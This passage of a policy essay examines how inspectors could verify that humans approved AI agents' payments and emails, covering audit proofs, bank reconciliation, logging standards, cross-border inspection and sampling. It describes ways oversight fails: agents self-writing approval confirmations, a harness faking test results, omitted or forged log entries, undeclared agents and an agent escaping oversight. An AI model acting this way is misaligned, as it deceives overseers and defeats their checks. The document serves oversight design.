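*Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, published in October 2026, examines what an inspector can conclude from incomplete records. Under its framework, a claim is auditable only if someone has specified the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the required records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agents always ask a human" does not meet this standard. A better claim would be that every payment above 100,000 euros that the manufacturer's agents sent in June complied with version 3 of its payment policy, which requires a person to approve the payee, account and amount beforehand. The company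 would also have to name the bank statement and the approval log as the records for reaching a verdict.

The inspector can then reach one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records establish a single violation. It is supported if evidence shows that the records captured every covered payment and that each payment complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the inspector names the missing record.

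Zhao proves that some records can never support such a claim. The proof is short. Let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be two possible histories of June. In *w*₁ the agents made 40 large payments, all with approval. In *w*₂ they made the same 40 and also a 41st, which nobody approved and which the company left out of its log. If *R(w)* stands for the records that the inspector can read, and she has only the company's log, then

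R(w₁) = R(w₂)

Any method that judges only from those records must give the same verdict in *w*₁ and *w*₂. "Supported" would be wrong in *w*₂, and "contradicted" would be wrong in *w*₁. A method that never gives a wrong verdict must therefore answer "undecidable".

This argument implies three conditions. The first is coverage. If an unapproved payment could have taken place without changing any independent record, no sound method can find the claim supported. The second, for the same reason, is independent evidence of authorisation. Suppose June had the same bank statement, but nobody approved one of the 40 payments and the agent wrote the approval itself. The inspector can't tell this June from the original if the company alone records approvals, or if the independent record leaves out a detail such as the payee. The third is that the log must be complete as well as intact. Signatures, hash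 chains and even hashes lodged with an outsider can't reveal the 41st payment, because it never entered the log.

A claim that a human approved every large payment by an agent is much easier to disprove than to prove. It is false if the bank's records show one such payment and a complete approval record from an independent writer contains no approval covering it.

The proofs assume that the company may leave actions out but never invents them, that independent writers record accurately, and that an approval under somebody's account came from that person. Real companies can violate all of these assumptions, but this mostly strengthens the negative results, since it adds ways for the same records to be consistent with a violation. A better objection is that the standard is very strict. Ordinary auditors accept a small risk of error and work from samples, which Zhao deliberately leaves aside.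 An inspector with only the company's log might reasonably say that compliance is likely, especially if she knows the company well, but she couldn't say that the log had established it.

### One claim in five states of evidence

Zhao illustrates the conditions with an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm says that a person approves every external email, but its policy requires only that each external email with an attachment fall within a grant. A grant is a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it beforehand. The inspector has to decide whether all external emails with attachments complied in March. Three logs are relevant: the agent's own, one from the authorisation server that issues grants, and one from the mail gateway that every external email must pass through.

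In state A, the inspector has only the agent's settings. These include an approval step but don't record any emails, so the inspector can't decide whether the claim about March is true. Similarly, an inspector who visits the manufacturer and sees that the approval gate is on would learn nothing about last June.

State B adds the logs for one email. The server recorded at 10:02:11 that the user approved a grant, and the gateway recorded delivery at 10:02:15 to the same recipient with the same attachment hash. This email complied, but proving the claim about March still requires a match for each of the other emails.

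State C is the most instructive for an approval rule. The agent sent a document to a press address after the user had apparently clicked a confirmation in its chat window. The gateway logged the delivery, but the server's log, which was complete for the relevant period, held no matching grant. This email alone contradicts the claim for the whole month. The user may well have wanted to send it, but the agent's own interface wrote the confirmation, and under the AIMS draft such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

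In state D, the agent's log lists no grant for an email, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The grant may never have existed, or its record may have been lost with the server's log. Zhao classes the email as undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate failing. This is fair to a careless firm, but a dishonest firm could exploit it by deleting a log that would prove a violation. An approval law should therefore make losing a required record an offence in itself, with a penalty at least close to the one for a missing approval. The law would have to exempt deletion at the end of a statutory retention period.

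In state E, the agent's signed and hash-chained log passes verification and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its normal path, its log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The fourth email stays undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

The case is a teaching example, and Zhao says nobody has tested the method yet. It would be worth testing with real inspectors, because "undecidable" is awkward to report to a ministry that wants a yes or no answer.

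### Matching the log against a bank's records

For payments, the obvious independent record is the bank's. The inspector gets the June statement directly from the bank and checks that each payment above the threshold matches an entry in the approval log by account, amount and time. A payment without an approval means that the payment bypassed the approval gate or that the log is missing an entry. She then checks each approval for a matching payment. An approval without a payment may be harmless, if the order expired or the bank rejected it, but the entry may also have been invented.

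If the statement shows 41 large payments and the log shows only 40 approvals, she faces the problem from state E. An accountant may have made the extra payment by hand, in which case the rule on agents doesn't apply. The simplest solution is to give agents their own bank credentials, or even their own account, so that the bank's record separates their payments from everyone else's. The "know your agent" mechanism in the Chinese payment industry's convention might help banks do this.

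The bank can also solve the backdating problem. Before sending the order, the gate could compute a digest of the manager's signed approval and put it in the payment's reference line. Nobody can produce that digest until the approval exists, so the bank's copy of the 10:03 order would prove that the approval existed by then, without revealing its contents to the bank. An approval signed at three in the afternoon would have a different digest from the one in the order.

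Dai and colleagues provide good evidence that two-way matching works. They ran a separate process that recorded every message between the harness and the model, every program that started and every file that changed. The harness could not write to this process. A script then looked for entries in this outside record that were missing from the agent's log, and for log entries with no outside counterpart. This exposed all 28 false records that had passed the hash-chain test. In a later test on new runs, with matching rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations. It flagged none of the 84 unaltered records as containing invented or changed material.

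The matching rules need care, however. In an earlier test on 115 unaltered records, the script wrongly flagged 37 when it used only the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand. It wrongly flagged only one after they added more exceptions, some of which they wrote after reading the records. A bank reconciliation would need similar exceptions for things like refunds, fees and currency conversion, but each exception would also give a cheat a way to hide a payment.

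The choice of outside record matters too. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test into a success before showing the result to the model. The record of messages then contained the same false result as the agent's log. A separate record of what the computer had done showed the failure in all 11 runs where the software test had failed. The equivalent at the manufacturer would be software that shows the manager one payee, logs that payee and pays another. The approval log would look correct, but the bank statement would show who was actually paid.

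A mail gateway can provide a record of emails to check against the agent's log, as the bank does for payments, but in Zhao's example the company's own staff run it. That is independent enough for an internal audit, since the agent's team can't alter the gateway's log. It isn't independent enough for a regulator, because the company owns both the gateway and the agent and could edit both logs if enough people cooperated. An outside email provider's log would be better evidence. If the company has several providers or banks, the inspector also needs a complete list of them, because reconciliation won't reveal a payment from an account she doesn't know about.

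Other actions on the likely short list leave weaker outside evidence. An official decision usually produces a letter, but each applicant holds only their own. If a company deletes records from a live database on its own servers, there may be no outside trace, though if a cloud company hosts the database, that company might have one. Commands to industrial machinery often leave records only in the operator's own equipment, although outsiders would notice a power cut. An agent that has escaped its operator's oversight may also act without leaving any entry in the log meant to cover it.

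The third premise is therefore strongest for payments. A signed approval and a bank record can show that somebody used the manager's key to approve a specific payment before it was made, and a full reconciliation can show that every other payment from the listed accounts also had an approval. For deletions on a company's own machines, the log will usually be evidence only to people who already trust the company.

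### Logging standards and their status

ISO/IEC 24970, on logging by AI systems, is the main international standard in preparation. Smith reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage (*Two standards, one architecture*, 2026), and Zhao reported that it was still there in September. The German standards body, DIN, lists it for adoption in Germany and across Europe in its project record, *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

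CEN's draft *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) has general aims such as monitoring and troubleshooting. According to its introduction, developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is running. That makes sense for finding faults, but an approval law would specify the essential entries in advance. *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association VDE, lists the required log content as mainly error details, how the system handled the error, times, components and, where privacy permits, user identities. Human intervention also triggers an entry, so an approval could appear in the log. But the draft imposes no fixed format, and its data model is only an example.

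The European draft, *prEN 18229-1*, builds on the ISO text and is meant to help companies comply with the AI Act's logging article. CEN, the European standards committee, sent it out for comment in May 2026 and plans to publish it in May 2027, about six months before the Act's main duties begin. It was "under approval" when Zhao checked on 29 September. If the EU formally cites the finished standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

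The draft's purpose only partly overlaps with that of an approval rule. It defines harm as damage to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights, and damage to property counts only where it can lead to one of these. The manufacturer's loss of 250,000 euros to a fraudster would probably not count as harm. The draft's table of contents mentions the people involved in a review only under remote biometric identification, which matches the Act. Its definition of an "event" could still be useful, because it includes an expected change that doesn't happen. A system could therefore log the absence of an approval as an event.

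The draft also defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness". In the work on hash chains, integrity means only that nobody has changed the entries, so a log can have it and still leave out half of what happened. A government that promised "logs with full integrity" could mean either, but only the draft's definition would require the log to include the 41st payment.

The AI security standard from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, comes closest to requiring the record in the table above. Kainan and Hershman quote it as requiring logs of security-critical actions to include "approver identity, timestamp, action parameters, and decision outcomes". This covers the exact action, which the AIMS draft leaves out, but not what the approver saw. The standard is voluntary, and its online text can still change.

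Kainan and Hershman's own proposal, *Agentic process evidence*, is a detailed format for signed statements about agents' work. Each statement identifies a result, such as a change to a program, and cites the digests of the logs from all the sessions that produced it. A gate outside the agent's control can then block the program's release if the statement is missing or a log doesn't match its digest, which is a sensible way to treat missing evidence. The format also distinguishes the owner, who is accountable for the work, from the reviewers, who looked at it.

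The format is too loose to serve as an approval record. An owner is mandatory but reviewers are generally optional, and the supervised-programming example names the same person as both. The reviewer field holds a login or email address, but not when the reviewer made her decision or what she saw. The signature covers the whole statement, which the software creates when the work is finished, so it doesn't show that anyone approved a particular step beforehand. In the customer-service example, an agent denies a refund 17 seconds after the session starts, and the statement names an owner but no reviewer. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't prove a statement true or complete, and they report no results from using the system. Their company sells software for storing such files, so it has an interest in the format's success.

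| Text | Status in autumn 2026 | Usefulness for an approval record |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft | Human interventions can trigger entries, but the 2025 draft fixed no format |
| prEN 18229-1 | Draft under approval | Focuses on health, safety and fundamental rights |
| AIMS | Early working draft | Requires tamper-evident records, but not the recipient or amount |
| OWASP requirement | Published, voluntary | Approver, time, exact parameters and outcome |
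| *Agentic process evidence* | Proposal from one company | Signed link between a result and its logs, with reviewers optional |

Governments could combine the useful parts of these texts into one format fairly quickly, but a common format wouldn't settle which records an inspector may rely on. That would require naming an independent party to write the records for each type of covered action, such as the bank for payments. Zhao recommends adding this requirement to current guidance, along with a rule that ties each approval to the action's exact details. The countries would also have to agree on one encoding, or the same payment would produce different digests in A and B.

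Someone also has to confirm who holds each key. B's inspector can check that a signature matches a public key, but she can't tell from the match whether the key belongs to a purchasing manager or a server, or whether the manager still worked there in June. A domestic regulator could get this from the company's staff records or an approved identity service. Across a border, A would have to certify its approvers' identities in a form that B accepts, and none of the five texts sets up such an arrangement.

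## Checking compliance inside another country

Country A's own regulator could compare the manufacturer's approval log with its bank statement and conclude that the purchasing manager had approved the valve payment. The fourth premise is that an inspector from country B could do much the same without learning more than A can tolerate. Arms-control negotiators have worked on this kind of problem for decades, and their experience suggests that B could check large payments between the two countries fairly well but could check very little of what agents do on computers inside A.

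### What outsiders can count and see

Arms control is easiest to verify for objects that are big, few and slow to change. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a "smart" weapon may look just like a "dumb" one, because the difference is in the software. Cold War negotiators had a similar problem, since missiles were easier to observe than the warheads they carried. Several treaties therefore limited whole classes of missiles instead of only the nuclear-armed ones. These limits ruled out some conventional missiles too, but the other side could check compliance.

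*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small an AI data centre has to be before outsiders can no longer find it. A data centre with the power of about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, draws some 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look unusual on a building of its size. An automated classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 chips the cooling equipment resembles a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. Sales records also help. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for.

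An approval rule has none of these advantages. Any company with a bank account could use an agent, and the agent needs no special facility. Running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download them and run the model without telling the developer. The model may also run in a data centre in country C while the agent spends money in A, so B could monitor every AI chip in A and still miss the agent.

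The manufacturer's staff could also change the settings in minutes, switching the approval gate on for an inspection and off again that afternoon. Lamberth and Scharre consider this the main weakness of inspecting military software, because a state can update a program far faster than it can build another missile. They suggest devices that monitor the software continuously, but warn that a routine update just before a conflict could look like a breach. A false alarm about a purchasing agent would matter much less, but software companies update such products so often that B would probably start ignoring the alarms.

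An approval rule also requires B to check more than a cap on computing power would. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* explains that an inspector verifying a cap only has to find the large clusters of chips, and doesn't need to know what they are doing. An approval rule forbids every covered action that lacks approval, so B would have to establish that A's records are accurate, that the recorded actions had approval, that the declared agents did nothing else, and that A has no undeclared agents. All four checks would have to be reliable, because a government that wants to cheat will do it wherever they are weakest.

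### Six layers of verification, applied to approvals

Most research on checking AI agreements concerns the most powerful models. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, argue that verification could help the two countries cooperate more on risks that cross borders. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the most detailed account of how one state might check another. It describes six largely independent layers of verification, three technical and three based on people. These layers are designed for projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months. They would be much less useful for checking an approval rule, because an AI agent that makes purchases uses far less computing power.

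| Layer | Could it detect a missing approval? | An undeclared deployment? | A false log? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Only if the approval gate also runs on secure hardware | No, unless nearly all capable chips have them | Partly, if the log leaves out something the model produced | Features exist, but attackers could probably defeat them |
| Network taps between chips | No | No, if the agent runs elsewhere | Partly, for the same reason | In development |
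| Power meters and similar sensors | No | No, because the agent is too small | No | In development |
| Whistleblowers | Yes, if an insider knows | Yes, if an insider knows | Yes, if an insider knows | Usable now |
| Interviews with staff | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, if approvers disown approvals in their names | Usable now |
| National intelligence | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | In use, but the evidence is hard to share |

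With the right security features, an AI chip could sign a certificate showing which model produced which output from which input. If the purchasing agent asked to make a 41st large payment in June and the manufacturer left the request out of its log, the certificate would contradict the log. But the manager approves payments on her phone and the bank carries them out on its own computers, so the chip holds no evidence of either step.

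In principle, this layer could cover even small deployments of a leading model, provided that every copy of the model stayed encrypted and would run only on secure chips. A model released for anyone to download can't meet that condition. The chips themselves also aren't secure enough yet. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Owners may have to replace chips that have hardware flaws, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

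Network taps copy some of the data that passes between chips, so that an inspector can compare it with what the owner declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster. It offers raw evidence of how the owner used the chips, but deliberately leaves open whether that use complied with the rules, which is the main question for an approval rule. Power meters don't help, because approved and unapproved payments use the same amount of electricity.

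Whistleblowers are more promising. If a company routinely backdates approvals, the employees who sign them and whoever edits the log know about it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites the American financial regulator's whistleblower programme as a model. The programme pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than two billion dollars since 2010.

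A government that is cheating may try to find out who talked. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore suggests that A regularly send relevant employees to a building that B's inspectors have secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that A couldn't identify an informant by the length of the visit. Employees could also read their employer's declarations there, on a screen that neither side's officials can see, and say whether the declarations are true. This might work for a few AI companies, but not for every factory that uses an AI agent for purchasing. An anonymous channel with a reward is more realistic for factories, though in a small firm only one or two people, possibly including the owner, may know that the approval gate is off.

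An inspector could interview the purchasing manager, show her thirty approvals, and ask which ones she remembers. A few would be made up by the inspector, and the rest would come from the company's log, signed with her key. If she rejects the made-up ones and also several from the log, somebody else has probably used her key. This could work with a manager who approves a few large payments a week, but someone who handles 240 requests a day wouldn't remember them. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent, since it gives inspectors the right to interview a facility's staff.

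B's intelligence agencies don't need A's permission to investigate, and they may well learn that A's government has ordered companies to ignore the rule. But they are unlikely to spend much effort on a valve factory. B may also be unable to publish what they find without exposing a source, and other countries would then have to take B's word for it.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

A company might accept checks more readily if it could prove its compliance without opening its records. Engineers have built working prototypes of two techniques that could help.

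A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a computer whose hardware can certify which program is running inside it. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used one to show that an agent's answers had passed through a stated safety filter. The hardware computes a hash of the filter program when the program loads. For each answer, it signs a statement containing this hash and a hash of the question and answer. Anyone can compute the filter's hash from its published code and check whether it matches the signed one, while the rest of the agent stays private.

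The researchers then tried to cheat the system by altering the filter's code in 10 trials, the signed statement in 100 and the answer in another 100. The checks caught every attempt. The system made the agent about 34 percent slower on average. The computer cost 19 cents an hour instead of one cent, a trivial increase compared with a 250,000-euro payment.

The same method could certify an approval gate instead of a filter. B would then have good evidence that the published gate program had processed the valve payment. But B would still have to trust the hardware, which in the experiment meant trusting Amazon, the cloud provider. A European regulator might accept that, but China's government probably would not, and the US government would be just as reluctant to rely on a Chinese provider. The certificate also covers only what passes through the gate, so the manufacturer could run a second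 agent without a gate. Jin and colleagues warn against presenting their proof as a proof of safety, since a filter can run exactly as published and still make mistakes, and with an approval gate the approver is more likely to make a mistake than the program.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a system in which an agent proves that a client's order is within a limit without revealing the amount. The agent first commits to the amount *v* by publishing

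C = vG + rH

where *G* and *H* are fixed public values and *r* is a random number that hides *v*. The agent can't later claim a different amount for the same *C*. If the limit is *L*, anyone can compute

L·G − C = (L − v)G − rH

which is a commitment to *L − v*, the room left under the limit. The agent then proves that this hidden number is between zero and a fixed maximum. If the order were over the limit, *L − v* would be negative and the agent couldn't produce a valid proof. On an ordinary cloud processor the proof took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 to check.

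A proof about approvals would have to show, for each payment in the log, that the sum was below the threshold or that a certified approver had signed for it. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) sets out the general form of such a proof. The company publishes a statement, such as "this payment had valid authorisation", and proves that it holds private data that support the statement under the agreed policy. The paper uses an existing prototype to argue that this is feasible. It also keeps evidence of authorisation separate from evidence of what the agent did, so a valid proof doesn't show that the payment went out as approved.

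The proof applies to the number the company committed to, which may not be the real one. The manufacturer could commit to 25,000 euros and pay 250,000. Gopalakrishna considers this the technique's main limitation, more serious than the amount of computation it requires. The best remedy is for whoever holds the original record to sign the commitment, and for payments this would be the bank. Gopalakrishna also combined the proof with a certificate from secure hardware showing which program had read the number, but tested this only with a simulated certifying authority. Both remedies work only if the agent has no other way to make the payment.

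### Inspectors, auditors and test purchases

An on-site inspector can do things that no remote proof allows, such as watching the gate stop a payment, choosing which records to see, and asking why the accounts department has a second set of bank credentials. The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. But the United States has only a few dozen plants, and country A might have a hundred thousand companies with purchasing agents.

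Surprise visits would make a small staff more effective, though governments are wary of them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and the host has no right to refuse. No state has used this power. Scher also lists milder measures. Companies could keep records and hand over selected ones on request, or five employees from different departments could sign a statement that the company complies. Signed statements require few resources, but Scher expects them to fail against a competent cheat.

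A may prefer inspectors who don't work for B. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a national inspection office could hire citizens of third countries for interviews. A neutral body would be easier for A to trust with commercial secrets, but would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence that large states collect. Private auditors are another possibility. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) considers having accredited auditors confirm that chip exporters have checked who their customers are, and classes this as relatively established and not invasive. It also suggests that export checks could serve as a trial for later AI agreements. Auditors of approval gates would likewise confirm that a company had followed a procedure.

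An AI system could also act as the auditor. It could read the whole log inside a secure room and report only "compliant" or "not compliant". Its memory could then be erased, unlike a human auditor's. Both countries would first have to agree that the system was competent and that neither of them had tampered with it.

Test purchases need no access to the company's computers. B's inspectors could register a small supplier and send the manufacturer's agent an invoice for 150,000 euros. If the money arrives within three seconds, almost certainly nobody looked at the invoice. But if it arrives the next day, the inspectors learn very little, because software can delay a payment too. Test purchases would therefore catch careless companies more often than dishonest ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises similar objections to testing public AI products, namely that the operator may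 recognise the test and behave well, and that the tests miss systems that aren't open to the public. B would also need A's consent, since sending false invoices to foreign companies is otherwise likely to be a crime.

### What a sample of 300 can show

No inspector could read every approval in a large company, let alone a country, so she would take a random sample. If a share *p* of the logged actions lack approval and she checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is

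P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the records in a log are noncompliant, a random sample of 300 has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent, chance of including at least one of them. The size of the log hardly matters, so 300 records are enough whether it has ten thousand entries or ten million.

Sampling also protects secrets. The company first gives the inspector the single hash that represents its whole log. She then draws 300 row numbers at random, and the company opens only those rows. The hash stops the company from rewriting a bad row after she picks it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a similar method for AI companies' usage data, in which the inspector picks from a list of hashes and the company only has to keep the chosen records. The rules should count a row that the company can't or won't open as a missing approval.

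Rare violations are much harder to find. If one action in a thousand lacks approval, a sample of 300 records has only a 26 percent chance of including one, and the inspector would need about 3,000 records to reach 95 percent. If a fraudster made a single unapproved payment in a log of 20,000 records, the inspector would have a 1.5 percent chance of finding it with a sample of 300. Sampling is therefore better for judging whether a company generally follows the rule than for finding a single serious violation.

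The calculation also assumes that B's inspector samples from the pooled records of all of A's companies. Suppose 99 percent of the companies comply perfectly and 1 percent ignore the rule. If she visits ten companies and checks 30 actions at each, she has again checked 300 actions, but she has less than a 10 percent chance of visiting an offender. She would have to visit about 300 companies to raise that chance to 95 percent.

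These figures apply only to actions that the company logged. Suppose the manufacturer's log contains 10,000 payments, all with approval, and its agents made another 500 that bypassed both the gate and the log. Nearly 5 percent of its payments broke the rule. But *p* is zero within the log, so the inspector would find no violations in a sample of 300 or even in all 10,000 entries. This example illustrates Zhao's proof that signatures and hash chains can't support a claim of full compliance.

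She should therefore draw her sample from a list that the company doesn't control. The bank's list would contain all 10,500 payments. If she picked 62 payments from it and asked for the matching approvals, she would have a 95 percent chance of catching the manufacturer. Where no such list exists, taking a larger sample from the company's own list wouldn't solve the problem.

### Undeclared deployments

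A company can leave a whole agent out of its records as easily as a single payment. Suppose the manufacturer declares one purchasing agent, with a gate and a perfect log. An engineer also runs a second agent on his laptop, using a downloaded model and an accountant's bank password. The second agent's payments look like the accountant's to the bank. If B asks for a list of agents, the manufacturer's managers may leave out the second one in good faith because they don't know it exists.

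Research on data centres suggests that inspectors are unlikely to find such an agent by looking for its hardware. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. If serious AI research can stay hidden at that scale, so can an agent that pays invoices. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors who can't find hidden facilities monitor only the computing power that owners choose to disclose. They also leave aside how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

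Other traces may still lead to an undeclared agent. A company that sells access to a model knows which customers connect it to payment tools, at least if the model runs on the company's own servers. A bank might notice an accountant who enters forty orders a minute all day without a break. These are reasons to ask questions, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends a request for clarification first, then a focused investigation and more intrusive checks. An ordinary payroll program also enters orders quickly, so B shouldn't treat speed alone as evidence of a breach.

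Undeclared agents matter most when the government itself runs them. A company that hides an agent risks being fined, exposed by a dismissed employee, or dropped by its bank, whereas a ministry can order the bank to cooperate and make it a crime for the employee to talk.

### State secrets, personal data and national security

Even a willing company may not be allowed to show its log to a foreign inspector, who has only the powers that A grants her. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes the related point that a domestic regulator and a treaty body need very different things from checks on AI chips.

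Payment records contain trade secrets. If B's inspector passes the manufacturer's prices on to a competitor in B, the manufacturer may never find out why it lost its next contract. When the buyer is a shipyard or a state-owned energy company, the same information may be a state secret. China's law on state secrets, for example, covers economic and social development, so a company there could struggle to know in advance which invoices it may show. Partly because of such secrecy rules, the United States and China argued for more than a decade over inspections of the audit papers of Chinese companies listed in New York.

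Approval logs also contain personal data. They show who approved what and how quickly, and logs of official decisions may include details of a person's illness or debts. A's authorities could easily protect the approver's identity by certifying that key 58 belongs to a qualified purchasing manager without telling B who she is. Benefit applicants are harder to protect, because the inspector may need the details of a case to judge whether the official saw the right information.

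Many countries also restrict the export of data:

- China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Its personal information law has a similar rule.
- The EU's data protection regulation generally recognises a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance.
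- A 2025 American rule restricts transfers of sensitive personal data in bulk, including financial data, to China, Russia and four other countries.

These laws are a serious obstacle to inspections without a treaty, but a much smaller one to inspections under a treaty. China could give its approval in advance, the EU regulation refers to international agreements, and the American rule makes an exception for transfers that such agreements require. The inspector could also work inside A, on A's computers, and take home only the result. The laws do rule out the simplest approach, in which B's regulator writes to a company in A and asks for its log.

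Exemptions for national security are the worst obstacle, because governments want them. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's convention doesn't require members to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. An approval treaty would almost certainly contain a similar clause, and each state would want to decide for itself what the clause covers. B might worry little about a valve factory but a lot about an agent that A's intelligence service uses to probe hospital networks. The exemption would remove that agent from inspection.

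### Which settings are most checkable

Large payments between the two countries are the easiest to check, because B has its own evidence before it asks A for anything. When the manufacturer pays the valve supplier, the supplier's bank in B records the payer, the amount and the time. International anti-money-laundering standards require banks to send the payer's name and account number with such transfers and to keep the records for at least five years.

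B's regulator could list all payments of more than 100,000 euros that arrived from A in June and draw 300 at random. It would send this sample to A's regulator, which would obtain the approvals and return only the signed digest, the time and a certificate for the approver's key for each one. If each payment's reference line included the approval's digest, B could check that the two digests match without seeing the invoice. B could also detect an approval that A invented after the payment. A would reveal almost nothing new, since B's banks already know the amounts and the payees.

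| Setting, from most to least checkable | Records outside the deployer's control | What B could confirm | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large payments from A to B | Banks in both countries | A certified key approved the payment before it ran | Whether an agent started the payment |
| Data that agents in A send to B | The recipient's mail or cloud provider | The data arrived and an approval matches | What else the agent sent, and where |
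| Official decisions in A about B's citizens and companies | The letters they receive | A named official signed | Whether the official decided anything |
| Payments within A | A's banks | Whatever A's regulator passes on | B has no records of its own |
| Deletions and industrial controls in A | Sometimes a cloud company | Very little | The operator writes the log |
| A's military and intelligence agents | None that B can use | Practically nothing | The national security exemption |

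The fourth premise is therefore plausible for the first row, even between governments that don't trust each other much. For payments within A, it holds only if B trusts A's regulator, which may be reasonable between friendly countries. It fails for the last two rows.

The gap in the first row remains a problem. If B finds a payment without an approval, A can reply that an accountant made it by hand, and B usually can't prove otherwise. The Cold War solution of regulating the whole class would help. The two countries could require a signed human approval for every company payment above the threshold that crosses their border, whether a person or an agent started it. Inspectors would no longer have to look for agents, because even an undeclared agent's payments would need approval. Many companies already require a manager's signature for such sums, so the extra cost would probably be modest.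 The manufacturer could still avoid the check by paying through a subsidiary in country C, unless C joined as well.

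## Precedents for accepting another country's checks

For payments inside country A, country B has no bank records of its own and must rely on A's regulator. Governments already rely on each other's checks for pesticides, radios, medicines and smart light bulbs. Most of these arrangements are between friendly countries and cover products or laboratories, so they are only a partial guide to approval requirements. The closest case between rivals is the inspection of audit firms in China and Hong Kong, where the United States insisted on sending its own inspectors instead of relying on China's.

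### Test results, certificates and equivalent rules

A government can accept a foreign test result, a foreign certificate or a foreign rule, and each gives up more control than the one before. Suppose the software firm that sells the purchasing agent has the agent's approval gate tested in A. If B accepts only test results, B's regulator accepts the laboratory's report that the gate stopped all 500 unapproved payments, but decides for itself whether that is good enough. If B accepts certificates, a testing body in A decides whether the gate meets B's rules, and B lets the product in without reading the report. If B treats A's rules as equivalent, the gate only has to meet A's law, even where B's law differs.

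Recognition of another country's rules as equivalent can end suddenly, as it has twice under EU data protection law. The European Commission can declare that another country protects personal data essentially as well as the EU does, which lets companies send data there freely. It has made three such decisions for American companies that sign up to a set of privacy principles. The EU's highest court struck down the first two, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American intelligence agencies' access to the data. Each time, thousands of companies had to find another legal basis for their transfers. B would run a similar risk if it declared A's approval law equivalent and then learned that A's security services could order companies to bypass it.

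### Laboratory data

In the 1970s, American regulators found that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which tested many of the country's drugs and pesticides, had invented some of its results. The United States responded with rules on how laboratories must work, and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted an international version in 1981. These principles of Good Laboratory Practice cover how laboratories plan, perform, monitor, record and report safety studies (OECD 2015). They help an inspector reconstruct what the laboratory did, but they don't determine whether a chemical is safe.

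The OECD's system for the Mutual Acceptance of Data builds on these principles. According to the OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021), governments must accept safety data from another participating country if the laboratory followed the OECD's test methods and the principles. A pesticide maker can therefore run a study once instead of repeating it for every market. The system covers all 38 OECD members and seven other countries, and the OECD estimates that it saves about 309 million euros a year. Each government still decides whether to allow the pesticide, which probably made the system much easier to accept.

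Each country inspects its own laboratories, and about once a decade evaluators from other countries visit the national inspection programme to see whether it works. A country outside the OECD first joins provisionally. According to the OECD, it must already accept data from others while it builds its inspection programme, and it becomes a full participant only after the programme passes an evaluation. This order would be sensible for an approval agreement too, because other countries wouldn't have to rely on a country's inspectors until its programme had passed.

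The seven outsiders are Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. China has discussed provisional membership, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell's *China in Talks to Join the OECD System*, but joining could conflict with China's requirement that certain environmental studies be done there. So a government may want to keep checks at home even when an agreement would still let it ban the product.

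The system would suit approvals in one important respect, because B could evaluate A's single inspectorate instead of visiting a hundred thousand companies. But the evaluators would have to be good at finding invented records, since an agent's log can be faked, as Industrial Bio-Test's data were.

### The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States

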